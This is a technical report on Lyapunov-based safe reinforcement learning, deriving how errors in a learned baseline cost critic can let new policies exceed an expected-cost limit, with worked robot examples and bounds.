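# Errors in the learned baseline cost value in Lyapunov-constrained reinforcement learning

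## What does the Lyapunov constraint guarantee when the baseline's cost is known exactly?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act over a sequence of steps. Safe reinforcement learning also requires some other quantity, such as collisions, energy use or money spent, to stay within a limit both during and after training. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that starts from a policy known to respect the limit and improves it step by step, and proves that each new policy respects the limit too. The proof assumes that the old policy's expected future cost is known exactly, but in any large problem a neural network has to estimate it. How much damage a wrong estimate does depends on where the proof uses the exact value, so this report covers the exact case first.

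### A task with a limit on the side

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the lobby to a ward. It can take a crowded corridor, which is quick but causes one bump per crossing, or an empty yard, which is slow but causes none. The hospital allows an average of half a bump per delivery.

The usual model for such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has states x (where the robot is), actions a (where it turns), probabilities P(x'|x,a) of reaching state x' after action a in state x, and a task cost c(x,a), here the minutes spent. Each episode begins in a state x0 and ends in a terminal state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|x) of choosing action a in state x. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a constraint cost d(x) that is never negative (one in the corridor, zero elsewhere) and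 a limit d0.

Write D_π(x) for the total constraint cost that policy π runs up, on average, from state x to the end of the episode. This is a value function, and it obeys a bookkeeping identity. The expected future cost from x equals the cost at x plus the expected future cost from wherever the next step leads:

D_π(x) = d(x) + Σ_a π(a|x) Σ_x' P(x'|x,a) D_π(x')

The right-hand side is defined for any function V in place of D_π. The Bellman operator T_π maps V to the current cost plus the expected value of V at the next state, and D_π is the function that T_π leaves unchanged. A policy is feasible if D_π(x0) ≤ d0, and the CMDP problem is to find the feasible policy with the lowest expected task cost.

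The limit applies to the average cost over episodes. A robot that takes the corridor on every second delivery has an expected cost of exactly 0.5 and is feasible, though half its deliveries involve a full bump. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a more extreme example, in which a policy has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average of 10 is well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. They found the same pattern in trained agents. On a simulated navigation task with a limit of 25, a standard algorithm, constrained policy optimization, averaged a cost of 19 per episode across three training runs, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

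The definition of safety in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes with the same proviso and a second one, that experimenters can only estimate the expectation because an exact average would take infinitely many episodes. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, call the expected-cost limit weaker than a hard bound at every step, and distinguish it from a bound on the probability of ever leaving the safe states. Even a correct proof about D_π(x0) therefore covers only the average cost.

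### Building a Lyapunov function from a feasible baseline

The common way to handle the limit is the Lagrangian method, which adds a weighted constraint cost to the task cost and adjusts the weight during training. Chow and colleagues object that this makes the policy safe only asymptotically, and policies during training may break the limit. They wanted a state-by-state test that they could apply to a new policy before the agent runs it.

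Chow and colleagues borrowed the Lyapunov function from control theory, where it is an energy-like quantity that is zero at the desired resting state, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system moves. It is usually used to certify stability, as Kushwaha and Biron describe. Chow and colleagues keep the requirement that the function never rises but drop the resting state. Their L(x) is more like an allowance for the constraint cost that the agent may still incur from state x.

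Suppose a feasible policy is already to hand, perhaps a very timid one. This is the baseline π_B, and D_B is its cost value. A function L that is never negative, and is zero once the episode has ended, counts as a Lyapunov function for this baseline if it meets two conditions:

(T_πB L)(x) ≤ L(x) at every state x before the end

L(x0) ≤ d0

In words, the cost d(x) plus the expected allowance after one step with the baseline must not exceed the agent's current allowance, and the allowance at the start must not exceed the limit.

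D_B itself meets both conditions, the first with equality, but it is a restrictive allowance because it does not use the baseline's spare budget, d0 − D_B(x0). Chow and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary cost ε(x) ≥ 0 to each step and define L(x) as the expected sum of d + ε from x to the end, under the baseline. The first condition then holds automatically, because L(x) equals ε(x) plus (T_πB L)(x) and ε is not negative. The second condition requires the expected total of ε over an episode to be at most d0 − D_B(x0).

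Given L, the method permits any policy π with (T_π L)(x) ≤ L(x) at every state. This is the first condition with the new policy's action probabilities in place of the baseline's. The baseline always satisfies it, so the set of permitted policies is never empty.

### Why every permitted policy is feasible

The argument takes a few lines. Let x0, x1, x2 and so on be the states that a permitted policy π passes through. At the first state the inequality gives

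L(x0) ≥ d(x0) + E[L(x1)]

The same inequality holds at x1, whatever x1 turns out to be, so d(x1) + E[L(x2)] can take the place of L(x1). After k such substitutions,

L(x0) ≥ E[d(x0) + d(x1) + … + d(x_{k−1})] + E[L(x_k)]

As k grows, the first expectation on the right approaches D_π(x0), and the leftover term is never negative. So D_π(x0) ≤ L(x0) ≤ d0, and π is feasible. The proof uses the baseline only to construct an L with L(x0) ≤ d0.

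Chow and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a slightly stronger assumption, that every stationary policy (one that does not change with time) ends its episode within some fixed number of steps T. This makes T_π a contraction, so applying it repeatedly drives any starting function towards D_π. One NIPS reviewer of *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argued that a hard bound on episode length under all stationary policies means the agent can never return to a state it has left, which is very restrictive and seems not to hold in the paper's own experiments. The objection is sound, but feasibility does not depend on the assumption. Since neither d nor L is ever negative, the inequality above caps the cost over any number of steps, whether or not the new policy ever finishes its episode. Feasibility only needs L to be finite, which holds if the baseline's episodes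 have finite expected length and the costs are bounded. Chow and colleagues also note that a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies each future cost by γ per step of delay, can replace the assumption.

### How large the auxiliary cost may be

Any ε that respects the budget gives a safe method. A good choice also leaves the new policy room to improve. Chow and colleagues choose ε by a linear programme, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints: maximise the sum of ε(x) over all states, provided that the expected total of ε along the baseline's path stays within d0 − D_B(x0). One unit of ε at state x uses up as much budget as the baseline's expected number of visits to x. The cheapest place to put it is the state that the baseline visits least, and the exact solution puts everything there:

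ε(x) = (d0 − D_B(x0)) / (expected visits to x) at the least-visited state, and 0 at all others

If the programme may only consider constant functions, the budget spreads evenly over the episode:

ε = (d0 − D_B(x0)) / (expected episode length under π_B)

Where the expected length is expensive to compute, the upper bound T can stand in for it. This makes ε smaller and the constraint tighter. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, restate the theory with discounting, where a constant ε per step adds up to ε/(1 − γ), so that

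ε = (1 − γ)(d0 − D_B(x0))

With γ = 0.99 each step gets a hundredth of the unused budget.

Suppose the hospital robot's baseline takes the corridor on one delivery in five. Then D_B(x0) = 0.2, and with d0 = 0.5 the unused budget is 0.3. Each delivery passes through two states, first the lobby and then either the corridor or the yard, so the constant version gives ε = 0.15. L is then 1.15 in the corridor, 0.15 in the yard and 0.5 in the lobby. A new policy that takes the corridor with probability p passes the test in the lobby if 1.15p + 0.15(1 − p) ≤ 0.5, which means p ≤ 0.35. The true limit is p = 0.5. The method is safe here but somewhat cautious, because half the unused budget went to the corridor and yard, where the robot has no decision to make.

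The solution of the full linear programme does worse. The corridor is the least-visited state, with 0.2 visits per delivery, so it receives ε = 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and its L rises to 2.5. The lobby test becomes 2.5p ≤ 0.5, or p ≤ 0.2, so the robot may not use the corridor any more often than before. If all the budget had gone to the lobby, p could have risen straight to 0.5. Chow and colleagues justify the programme with the hope that a larger ε makes the permitted set larger and more likely to contain an optimal policy, but in this small case the largest total ε gives the robot no extra freedom. The formula also fails for a state that the baseline never visits, because it divides by zero. The limit still holds in every version, since each keeps L(x0) at or below d0.

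### The constraint at a single state

Algorithms use the test in a different but equivalent form. Define Q_L(x,a) as d(x) + ε(x) plus the expected L at the next state after action a: the allowance, seen from the point where the agent has already picked its first action. Averaging Q_L over the baseline's actions gives back L(x). Averaging it over the new policy's actions gives (T_π L)(x) + ε(x). Put both into (T_π L)(x) ≤ L(x), and the condition becomes

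Σ_a (π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)) Q_L(x,a) ≤ ε(x)

or (π − π_B)·Q_L ≤ ε for short. This is the Lyapunov constraint. The new policy may shift probability towards costlier actions so long as the shift raises the expected Q_L at that state by no more than ε. In the lobby Q_L is 1.30 for the corridor and 0.30 for the yard, so moving the corridor's probability from 0.2 to p raises the average by p − 0.2, and the ceiling of 0.15 gives p ≤ 0.35 as before.

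The limit on whole episodes thus becomes one linear inequality per state. If the number of actions is finite, solving a small linear programme at each state gives the best permitted action probabilities.

With discounting and a constant ε there is a further simplification. Every Q_L(x,a) then equals the baseline's own cost value Q_D(x,a) plus the same number, ε/(1 − γ), and that number cancels because both sets of action probabilities sum to one. What remains is

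(π − π_B)·Q_D ≤ (1 − γ)(d0 − D_B(x0))

Both sides of the inequality now depend on a single unknown, the baseline's expected constraint cost. It determines the ranking of actions at every state on the left and the budget available to distribute on the right.

### Repeating the step

One update from a conservative baseline may improve the policy only slightly, so Chow and colleagues repeat it. Their safe policy iteration starts from a feasible policy π_0. In round k, it computes the cost value of the current policy π_k, solves for ε and builds L with π_k as the baseline. It then computes the expected task cost of π_k and uses it to choose, at each state, the permitted action probabilities with the lowest expected task cost. These probabilities define π_{k+1}, the baseline for the next round.

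When the baseline's cost is known exactly, the algorithm has three proven properties. First, it has consistent feasibility, meaning that if π_k is feasible, so is π_{k+1}. This follows from applying the argument above in each round, and by induction every policy in the sequence stays within the limit, including those the agent runs during training. Second, the expected task cost never rises between rounds at any state. Third, the sequence of policies converges if both optimisation steps include a small extra term to break ties.

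With the constant ε, the robot's permitted corridor probability rises from 0.2 to 0.35, 0.425 and then 0.4625, halving the distance to 0.5 each time and never passing it. Chow and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles, using an exact model of the environment. It produced feasible policies with good returns at every obstacle density tested, from 0 to 0.5. The Lagrangian solutions were near-optimal in most settings but began to exceed the limit as the obstacles grew denser, which Chow and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

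### Feasibility is cheap, optimality is expensive

So far nothing has required the baseline to be any good at the task. To find the best feasible policy is a different matter, since that policy has to lie inside the permitted set. Write π_opt for it. Chow and colleagues show first that some auxiliary cost turns L into exactly the cost value of π_opt. Nobody can compute this cost without knowing π_opt, but its size at state x is at most

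ε_max(x) = 2 T D_max TV(x)

where D_max is the largest one-step constraint cost and TV(x) is the total variation distance between the two policies at x, meaning the amount of probability that one would have to move between actions to turn the baseline into π_opt. They then use ε_max itself as the auxiliary cost. Their Assumption 1 requires that ε_max be nowhere larger than the smaller of two numbers: (d0 − D_B(x0))/T, and D_max (T D_max − D̄)/(T D_max + D̄), where D̄ is the highest expected cost that any policy can incur from any state. The first number keeps L(x0) within the limit. The second ensures that π_opt passes the test at each state. Under this assumption the permitted set contains an optimal policy, and ordinary dynamic programming over the set finds it.

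The paper acknowledges that the assumption is hard to verify, because verifying it requires a good estimate of the distance to a policy that has not been found yet. One NIPS reviewer called the condition "not verifiable computationally".

The assumption is also extremely restrictive. The paper's standard grid-world setting has a limit of 5, at most 200 steps and a cost of 1 per obstacle hit. There, even a baseline that never hits anything could differ from π_opt in at most 1/16,000 of its probability at any state. If π_opt uses up the whole limit, as it typically does when the limit matters, the assumption holds only for a baseline that is itself optimal. This is because moving TV(x) of probability at one state changes the expected future cost by at most TV(x) times T D_max, which is half of ε_max(x). Over at most T steps, the gap between d0 and D_B(x0) then cannot exceed T/2 times the largest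 ε_max. The assumption requires that gap to be at least T times the largest ε_max, so both can be true only if ε_max is zero everywhere.

The optimality theorem is therefore of little use in the cases where anyone would want a cost limit. Chow and colleagues do not rely on it for safe policy iteration, which they say has no optimality guarantee, though it often ends near an optimal policy in their tests. It fails to do so in the hospital robot example with the full linear programme for ε, where the corridor probability stays at 0.2 forever, although the policy is still feasible.

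### What the feasibility proof uses

Chow and colleagues (2019) describe the theory as proved for a finite CMDP with a known model, and their own claim of safety at every update sets aside errors from function approximation. Taken apart, the proof that a new policy keeps the limit rests on these premises:

- The baseline is feasible. If D_B(x0) is above d0, the budget for ε is negative and no Lyapunov function of this form exists.
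- D_B is the true expected constraint cost of this particular baseline. It has to be right at x0, where it sets the size of ε, and at every state and action that the constraint compares.
- The expected episode length (or visit count) that divides the unused budget is exact, or errs on the long side. The discounted version does without it.
- L is finite, never negative, and zero once the episode is over.
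- The new policy satisfies the Lyapunov constraint at every state it can reach, including states the baseline never visits.
- The agent then runs exactly that policy, in an environment with the same transition probabilities and the same costs as the ones behind L.

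## How is the baseline's cost estimated in the deep learning versions?

In a small environment with a known model, a computer can find D_B by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. A robot that steers by camera images has far too many states for that, and its transition probabilities are unknown. In 2018, Chow and colleagues therefore replaced the exact value with a neural network, the cost critic, and fitted it to recorded experience. They gave two algorithms for problems with finitely many actions: safe DQN, which adapts the deep Q-network method, and safe DPI, an approximate form of safe policy iteration. In 2019 they added versions for continuous actions, such as a robot's speed and turning rate.

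### Two networks and a ratio

Safe DQN and safe DPI both use the constant version of the auxiliary cost, so they need the expected cost and the expected episode length of the current policy π_k, which serves as the baseline. One network, Q̂_D(x,a), estimates the constraint cost from state x to the end of the episode if the agent takes action a first and follows π_k afterwards. Another, Q̂_T(x,a), estimates the number of steps left on the same terms. Averaging each over π_k's action probabilities at the start gives D̂_B(x0) and T̂_B(x0). Then

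ε̂ = (d0 − D̂_B(x0)) / T̂_B(x0)

Q̂_L(x,a) = Q̂_D(x,a) + ε̂ · Q̂_T(x,a)

The formula for Q̂_L holds because a constant ε̂ added at every step totals ε̂ times the number of steps. For the hospital robot in the lobby, the exact values are Q_D = 1 for the corridor, two steps to go, and ε = 0.15, so Q_L = 1 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.30, as found earlier.

Errors in both networks affect ε̂. If the robot's networks gave a cost of 0.1 instead of 0.2 and a length of 1.6 instead of 2, ε̂ would be 0.4/1.6 = 0.25, which is two thirds too large. With a cost of 0.26 and the same wrong length, ε̂ would be 0.24/1.6 = 0.15, which is correct only because the two errors cancel.

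The ratio also ensures that the estimated allowance always satisfies one of the two Lyapunov conditions, L(x0) ≤ d0. The estimated allowance at the start is D̂_B(x0) + ε̂ · T̂_B(x0), which equals d0 whatever the two networks output, even before any training. Meeting this condition therefore gives no information about the real cost. The other condition, that the allowance never rises on average under the baseline, depends on the bookkeeping identity, which a fitted network satisfies only approximately.

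The budget d0 − D_B(x0) requires the baseline's cost value at only one state, x0, which could be estimated without a critic by averaging the cost of complete episodes. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021), a later method based on the same theory, estimates it this way from new episodes and uses the learned critic only to compare actions.

### How the networks learn

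The agent runs π_k and stores every step in a replay buffer: the state x, the action a, both costs and the next state x'. Training draws batches from the buffer and moves each network's estimate at (x,a) towards a target. In safe DQN the targets are

- constraint cost: y_D = d(x) + Σ_a' π_k(a'|x') Q̂_D(x',a')
- episode length: y_T = 1 + Σ_a' π_k(a'|x') Q̂_T(x',a')
- task cost: y = c(x,a) + Σ_a' π'(a'|x') Q̂(x',a')

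This is temporal-difference (TD) learning. Only the first step comes from data, and the network's own estimate at x' is used for the cost of the rest of the episode. Transitions recorded under an old policy can still be used, because the immediate result of taking action a in state x does not depend on which policy chose a. The target uses the current policy's action probabilities from x' onwards.

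In the task target, π' is the policy with the lowest estimated cost among those the Lyapunov constraint permits at x'. Taking this minimum favours actions whose cost the network underestimates, which biases the target downward. The constraint-cost target evaluates the baseline, so it averages over π_k's actions instead of taking a minimum and does not have this particular bias.

In safe DPI the task network evaluates π_k as well. Safe DPI fits its networks by least squares, whereas safe DQN takes single gradient steps. As printed, the least-squares fit adjusts the weights in the estimates at x and x' together. In an environment with random transitions, the solution differs from the true cost value even with unlimited data, because the squared error also penalises spread among the next-state estimates. A target network, which is a copy of the weights held fixed during the fit, avoids this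 problem, and Chow and colleagues used them in their experiments.

Frozen copies also introduce delay. In the grid-world experiments, each iteration had one new 100-step episode and ten training steps on batches of 128 transitions. The target networks changed every 10 iterations and the baseline every 50, so each baseline lasted for about five target updates. Each update propagates the new baseline's cost back by roughly one step. Even with a perfect fit every time, by the time the baseline changed again, Q̂_D would estimate the cost of following the current baseline for only about five steps and earlier baselines after that, while the route across the grid takes at least 24 moves. The size of the resulting error depends on how much successive baselines differ.

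### From the linear programme to a policy network

With the estimates in hand, the algorithm takes a batch of states and solves a small linear programme at each: choose the action probabilities with the lowest estimated task cost, subject to (π − π_k)·Q̂_L ≤ ε̂. For large action sets, Chow and colleagues add an entropy term that rewards randomness, with a weight τ. The solution then has the form

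π(a|x) ∝ exp(−(Q̂(x,a) + λ(x) Q̂_L(x,a)) / τ)

where a binary search at each state finds the multiplier λ(x). This gives up some task performance but leaves the constraint itself intact.

The programme produces action probabilities only at the sampled states. To get a policy for all states, the algorithm trains a policy network to imitate these solutions, a step called distillation. The training loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, averaged over the sampled states. A low average does not ensure that the network obeys the constraint at every state. Because the divergence is at most ln 2 (about 0.69), a network that copies 99 out of 100 solutions perfectly and always takes a forbidden action at the remaining state has an average loss of at most 0.007. At states outside the sample, the network has no solution to copy and extrapolates.

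Safe DPI has an optional brake, which is to move only part of the way to the new solution:

π_{k+1} = (1 − α) π_k + α π', with α between 0 and 1

Because the Lyapunov constraint is linear in the action probabilities, this also multiplies the permitted rise in Q̂_L by α. Smaller steps leave more of the estimated budget unused, which gives some protection against errors in the estimate, unless the baseline is over the limit.

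### Continuous actions: projecting the policy's parameters

When actions are continuous, the linear programme has infinitely many unknowns at each state, so Chow and colleagues use policy gradient methods, which adjust the weights θ of a policy network directly. They build on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which can learn from replayed data, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses fresh episodes from the current policy. The safe versions are called SDDPG and SPPO.

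SDDPG and SPPO both use discounting and set ε = (1 − γ)(d0 − D_B(x0)), so neither needs a network to estimate episode length. SDDPG fits its cost critic by minimising the squared Bellman residual, optionally on replayed data. SPPO uses generalized advantage estimation, which combines the costs observed over many steps with the critic's estimates and so relies less on any single estimate.

Their first way of imposing the constraint, θ-projection, takes the Lyapunov constraint at every state and simplifies it in stages. Let θ_B be the weights of the baseline. For a small change in weights, the rise in expected Q_L at state x is approximately (θ − θ_B)·g(x), where g(x) is the gradient of the expected Q_L with respect to the weights. This gives

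(θ − θ_B)·g(x) ≤ ε at every state x

There are still infinitely many states. Enforcing the worst case would mean optimising a maximum over states, which Chow and colleagues expected to be numerically unstable, so they average both sides over sampled states:

(θ − θ_B)·ḡ ≤ ε

where ḡ is the average of g(x). Since Q_L and Q_D again differ only by a constant, the cost critic is enough to compute ḡ. Inserting the formula for ε and dividing by 1 − γ yields

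D_B(x0) + (θ − θ_B)·ḡ / (1 − γ) ≤ d0

The left-hand side is a linear estimate of the new policy's total cost. The same constraint appears in Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017 and which doesn't use a Lyapunov function. The remaining difference is that CPO follows its update with a line search, trying shorter and shorter steps until sampled estimates satisfy its conditions, while SPPO does not. Chow and colleagues used SPPO as the stand-in for CPO in their comparisons.

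Averaging discards part of the original proof, which needs the constraint to hold at each state because the new policy's visit frequencies are not known in advance. The averaged constraint instead weights states by how often the baseline visits them. For example, let γ = 0.99 and the unused budget be 1, so that ε = 0.01. Suppose an update lowers the expected Q_D by 0.01 at 99 sampled states and raises it by 1 at the hundredth. The average rise is 0.0001, which is below ε, so the update passes. If the new policy then spends a tenth of its (discounted) time in the hundredth state, the average rise over its own visits is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.091, which adds 9.1 to the total cost. The policy exceeds the limit by 8.1, even though every value in the calculation was exact. The per-state constraint would have rejected the update because the rise of 1 at the hundredth state exceeds 0.01.

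### Continuous actions: projecting each action

The alternative, a-projection, keeps the constraint at individual states. The policy network proposes an action, and a final "safety layer" replaces it with the nearest action a that satisfies

Q_L(x,a) − Q_L(x,π_B(x)) ≤ ε

This runs at every state the agent reaches, so no averaging is involved. To make the layer fast, Chow and colleagues replace Q_L with a straight line through the baseline's action. Let h(x) be the gradient of Q_L with respect to the action at that point. The corrected action is then

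a = π_θ(x) − λ h(x), with λ = max(0, [h(x)·(π_θ(x) − π_B(x)) − ε] / (h(x)·h(x)))

Suppose the baseline's action is 0, the network proposes 1, the permitted rise ε is 0.1, and Q_L rises by 0.2a + 0.4a² as a moves away from 0. The slope at 0 is 0.2, so the layer allows a = 0.5. The true rise there is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, twice the permitted amount, and the error again comes only from the linear approximation, since the critic is exact.

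With a learned critic, the layer also depends on the network's slope, but TD learning fits the network's values. A network can be close to the right value at every recorded action and still have a poor slope between those actions. Where the critic is flat, h(x) is zero and the layer allows any action.

The policy that the agent runs can differ from the one that satisfies the constraint in two further ways, through copying errors and exploration noise. The correction needs the baseline's action, and the baseline has its own safety layer, which needs the action of the baseline before it. Sikchi and colleagues point out that storing all these policies takes memory that grows with every update. Distilling each policy into a single network avoids the growth, but they found that the copying errors led to frequent violations. Exploration noise matters because the safety layer is derived for deterministic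 policies. In *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, the 2020 conference version of the work, Chow, Nachum and colleagues derive it this way but run Gaussian policies, which scatter actions around a mean. If Q_L curves upwards, its average over the scattered actions is higher than its value at the mean. This version also adds an optional parameter η(x) that pulls the proposed action towards the baseline's before the correction.

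Anyone who reimplements these algorithms has to correct some sign errors in the published equations. The printed gradient step in safe DQN moves the critic away from its target, and the printed equation for the multiplier λ(x) sets a sum of non-negative terms to zero. The 2019 preprint adds λh(x) to the action instead of subtracting it, an error the conference version corrects. Sikchi and colleagues could not obtain the original SDDPG code and wrote their own, so their SDDPG results come from a reimplementation.

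### What stands in for each premise

The table compares the premises of the exact proof with their replacements.

| Exact proof | Safe DQN and safe DPI | SDDPG and SPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exact cost value of the baseline | Critic fitted by TD learning to replayed data | Critic fitted to the Bellman residual (SDDPG) or by generalized advantage estimation (SPPO) |
| Exact or overestimated episode length | Second learned network | 1/(1 − γ), with no estimate needed |
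| Constraint holds at every reachable state | Linear programme solved at sampled states | Average over sampled states (θ-projection), or a check at each visited state (a-projection) |
| New policy satisfies the constraint exactly | Distilled copy of the solutions | Straight-line approximation in the weights or in the action |
| Baseline known to be feasible | Assumed as an input | Assumed as an input |

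The last row leaves out a learning problem. Chow and colleagues assume a feasible baseline "without loss of generality" and suggest the policy that minimises the constraint cost as an example. In a large environment, finding that policy and confirming that it is feasible both require estimating costs. Sikchi and colleagues obtained their starting policies by training on the constraint cost alone, but on one of their 12 simulated tasks this never produced a safe policy. In the 2018 learning experiments, Chow and colleagues started from a randomised policy to make the tasks harder, so those runs did not meet the proof's conditions at the start.

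Chow and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on accurate networks, more openly with each version. In the 2018 paper, they claim the properties of safe policy iteration for safe DPI only if the function approximations "have low errors", and they don't specify how low.

In the 2019 preprint, Chow and colleagues claim safety "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation". They acknowledge that a bad step can produce an infeasible policy, and propose a recovery update and a lowered limit as remedies. By 2020, they describe the policies in the abstract as "near-safe" rather than safe, and write that their algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee" because the algorithms do not account for approximation error.

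No theorem in the 2018 paper or the 2019 preprint contains a term for critic error. The 2018 lemma that bounds the change in task cost between two policies applies to exact values. The only numbered proposition in the preprint's account of the new algorithms gives the formula for the corrected action. Neither paper therefore quantifies "low errors" or derives how much excess cost a given error in Q̂_D could cause.

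## How far over the limit can a wrong cost estimate push the new policy?

The feasibility proof still works, with one correction, when a wrong critic replaces the exact cost value. Each step of the new policy has a remainder, which measures how far the critic's estimate at that step disagrees with its own estimates for the next step. The policy's cost exceeds the limit by at most the sum of these remainders with the sign reversed. The derivation is elementary, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proves a closely related result for a different algorithm.

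### Adding the critic's error to the proof

Take the version without discounting first. Let L̂(x) be the average of Q̂_L(x,a) over the baseline's action probabilities, with L̂ = 0 once the episode has ended. The Bellman residual of the estimate is

b(x,a) = Q̂_L(x,a) − [d(x) + ε̂ + Σ_x' P(x'|x,a) L̂(x')]

The bracket contains the cost of the current step, the auxiliary cost and the average estimate at the next state. For the exact Q_L, b is zero everywhere. A negative b means the estimate for action a is too low to be consistent with the critic's estimates one step later. TD learning is meant to bring b to zero, because its targets are samples of the bracket.

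The algorithm enforces (π − π_B)·Q̂_L ≤ ε̂ at each state. Since π_B·Q̂_L is L̂(x), this is the same as

π·Q̂_L ≤ L̂(x) + ε̂

Now replace Q̂_L on the left with the bracket plus b. The auxiliary cost appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

d(x) + E_π[L̂(x')] ≤ L̂(x) − E_π[b(x,a)]

With b = 0 this is the condition from the exact proof. The same repeated substitution, from x0 to the end of the episode, gives

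D_π(x0) ≤ L̂(x0) − E_π[Σ_t b(x_t,a_t)]

As shown earlier, L̂(x0) always equals d0, so

D_π(x0) − d0 ≤ −E_π[Σ_t b(x_t,a_t)]

The left-hand side is the excess cost. The right-hand side adds up the critic's residuals along the path of the new policy.

The summing step is a standard identity. Liu, Li and Wei (2025), in *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation*, state it as a general performance difference lemma, in which the gap between a policy's true value and any function V equals the sum of V's one-step errors, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves the same fact and describes it as well known, and the textbook treatment in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) covers fixed-length episodes. The rest of the argument comes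 from the Lyapunov method, where the enforced constraint limits the one-step change in L̂ under the new policy and the choice of ε̂ sets the starting value to d0.

With discounting, the bracket contains γ times the next estimate, and the residual at step t counts with weight γ^t. The auxiliary cost then drops out of b altogether, so b is simply the residual of the cost critic Q̂_D. Without discounting, the network that estimates episode length contributes as well:

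b = b_D + ε̂ · b_T

where b_D and b_T are the residuals of the cost network and the length network.

The exact proof did not require the new policy to finish its episodes. With a learned critic, the bound requires the new policy's expected episode length to be finite (or a discount), because negative residuals can keep accumulating over longer episodes. A time limit that cuts episodes short also adds a term to the bound, since L̂ need not be zero in the last state. If L̂ is positive there, the term can be dropped and the bound still holds. But a network can output a negative expected cost, which no real policy has, and the magnitude of that output then loosens the bound. Clipping the output at zero during both training and use removes this problem.

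### When the policy also misses the constraint

So far the new policy satisfies the estimated constraint at every state it visits. Copying errors, averaging over states and straight-line approximations all break that assumption. Let m(x) be the amount by which the policy misses the constraint:

m(x) = (π − π_B)·Q̂_L − ε̂

It is negative where the policy leaves some of the permitted rise unused. Putting m into the derivation turns the inequality into an equality:

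D_π(x0) − d0 = E_π[Σ_t m(x_t)] − E_π[Σ_t b(x_t,a_t)]

This accounts for all the excess cost, whether it comes from the policy step or the critic. In the earlier θ-projection example, the critic was exact, so b was zero and the excess of 8.1 came entirely from m.

In the safety-layer example, m was 0.1 at a single state. If m were 0.1 at every state, the policy would exceed the limit by 10 with γ = 0.99. The unused budget in the example was also 10.

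The equality also shows why a policy with a bad critic sometimes stays within the limit. If the agent gains no reward by using all of its permitted rise, m is negative and offsets part of the critic's error.

### Which residuals matter

Positive residuals never increase the bound. If b ≥ 0 everywhere, the critic is pessimistic, and any policy that satisfies the critic's constraint is feasible even if the cost estimates are far from the true values. More generally, a policy that satisfies the constraint is feasible as long as the residuals along its path do not add up to a negative number.

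If no residual is below −β, the worst case is simple:

- excess cost ≤ β × (expected episode length under the new policy), without discounting
- excess cost ≤ β / (1 − γ), with discounting

Wagener and colleagues proved the bound in the discounted line in another setting. Their algorithm, SAILR, lets a learning policy act until it proposes an action whose estimated cost exceeds that of a backup policy by more than η, and then takes the backup policy's action instead. They assume that no residual is below −σ and show that the combined policy's cost is at most the backup's estimated cost plus (σ + η)/(1 − γ). With the baseline as the backup and η = (1 − γ)(d0 − D̂_B(x0)), this bound becomes d0 + σ/(1 − γ). Their cost is a discounted probability of entering an unsafe state, and they test single actions instead of averages over actions, but the argument has the same structure. They also remark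 that their condition on the estimate amounts to a state-action Lyapunov function.

β must be very small to keep the bound close to the limit. In the 100-step grid-world experiments of Chow and colleagues, the stricter of the two limits was one obstacle hit per episode. An average residual of −0.01 hits per step raises the bound to two hits, twice that limit, because the error adds up over 100 steps. In the discounted case with γ = 0.99, the per-step error is also multiplied by 100.

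The critic's training loss is a poor measure of this sum because squaring removes the sign of each residual. On a 100-step path, a critic with a residual of −0.1 at every step has the same mean squared residual, 0.01, as a critic whose residuals alternate between −0.1 and +0.1. However, the first critic allows an excess of 10 and the second allows none. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes a similar point about learning from a fixed dataset. One of the two algorithms it analyses estimates average residuals, in which errors of opposite sign can cancel, and taking absolute values makes the performance bound useless for that algorithm.

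The loss also averages over recorded experience, whereas the bound averages over the states and actions of the new policy. This matters even if the recorded data cover all states and actions evenly, because the policy step favours actions that are good for the task and have a low estimated cost. Suppose two actions are equally good for the task and equally costly, but the critic underestimates the cost of one by 0.14 and overestimates the other by 0.14. Although the average error is zero, the linear programme places all of the extra probability on the underestimated action because that uses less of the permitted rise. The residuals along the new policy's path are therefore negative.

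Nobody can check the sum E_π[Σ b] in advance by measurement alone, because an unbiased estimate needs episodes from the new policy or old data reweighted to resemble them. Anyone who has run those episodes can add up the constraint cost directly.

### A ten-step example

Suppose a delivery robot makes a trip of exactly ten steps with a limit of d0 = 1. At each step it can go slowly, at an expected constraint cost of 0.02, or fast, at 0.30. The fast action saves time, so the method uses it as often as the constraint allows. Chow and colleagues use a constraint cost d(x) that depends only on the state, but the same derivation works for a cost d(x,a) that also depends on the action.

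The baseline always goes slowly. Its total cost is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, which leaves a budget of 0.8, or ε = 0.08 per step. The speed at one step has no effect on later steps, so at every step Q_L is higher for the fast action by 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. If the new policy goes fast with probability p, the Lyapunov constraint requires

0.28 p ≤ 0.08, so p ≤ 0.286

With an exact critic, the expected cost of the new policy is 10 × (0.02 + 0.28 × 0.286) = 1.0, which equals the limit.

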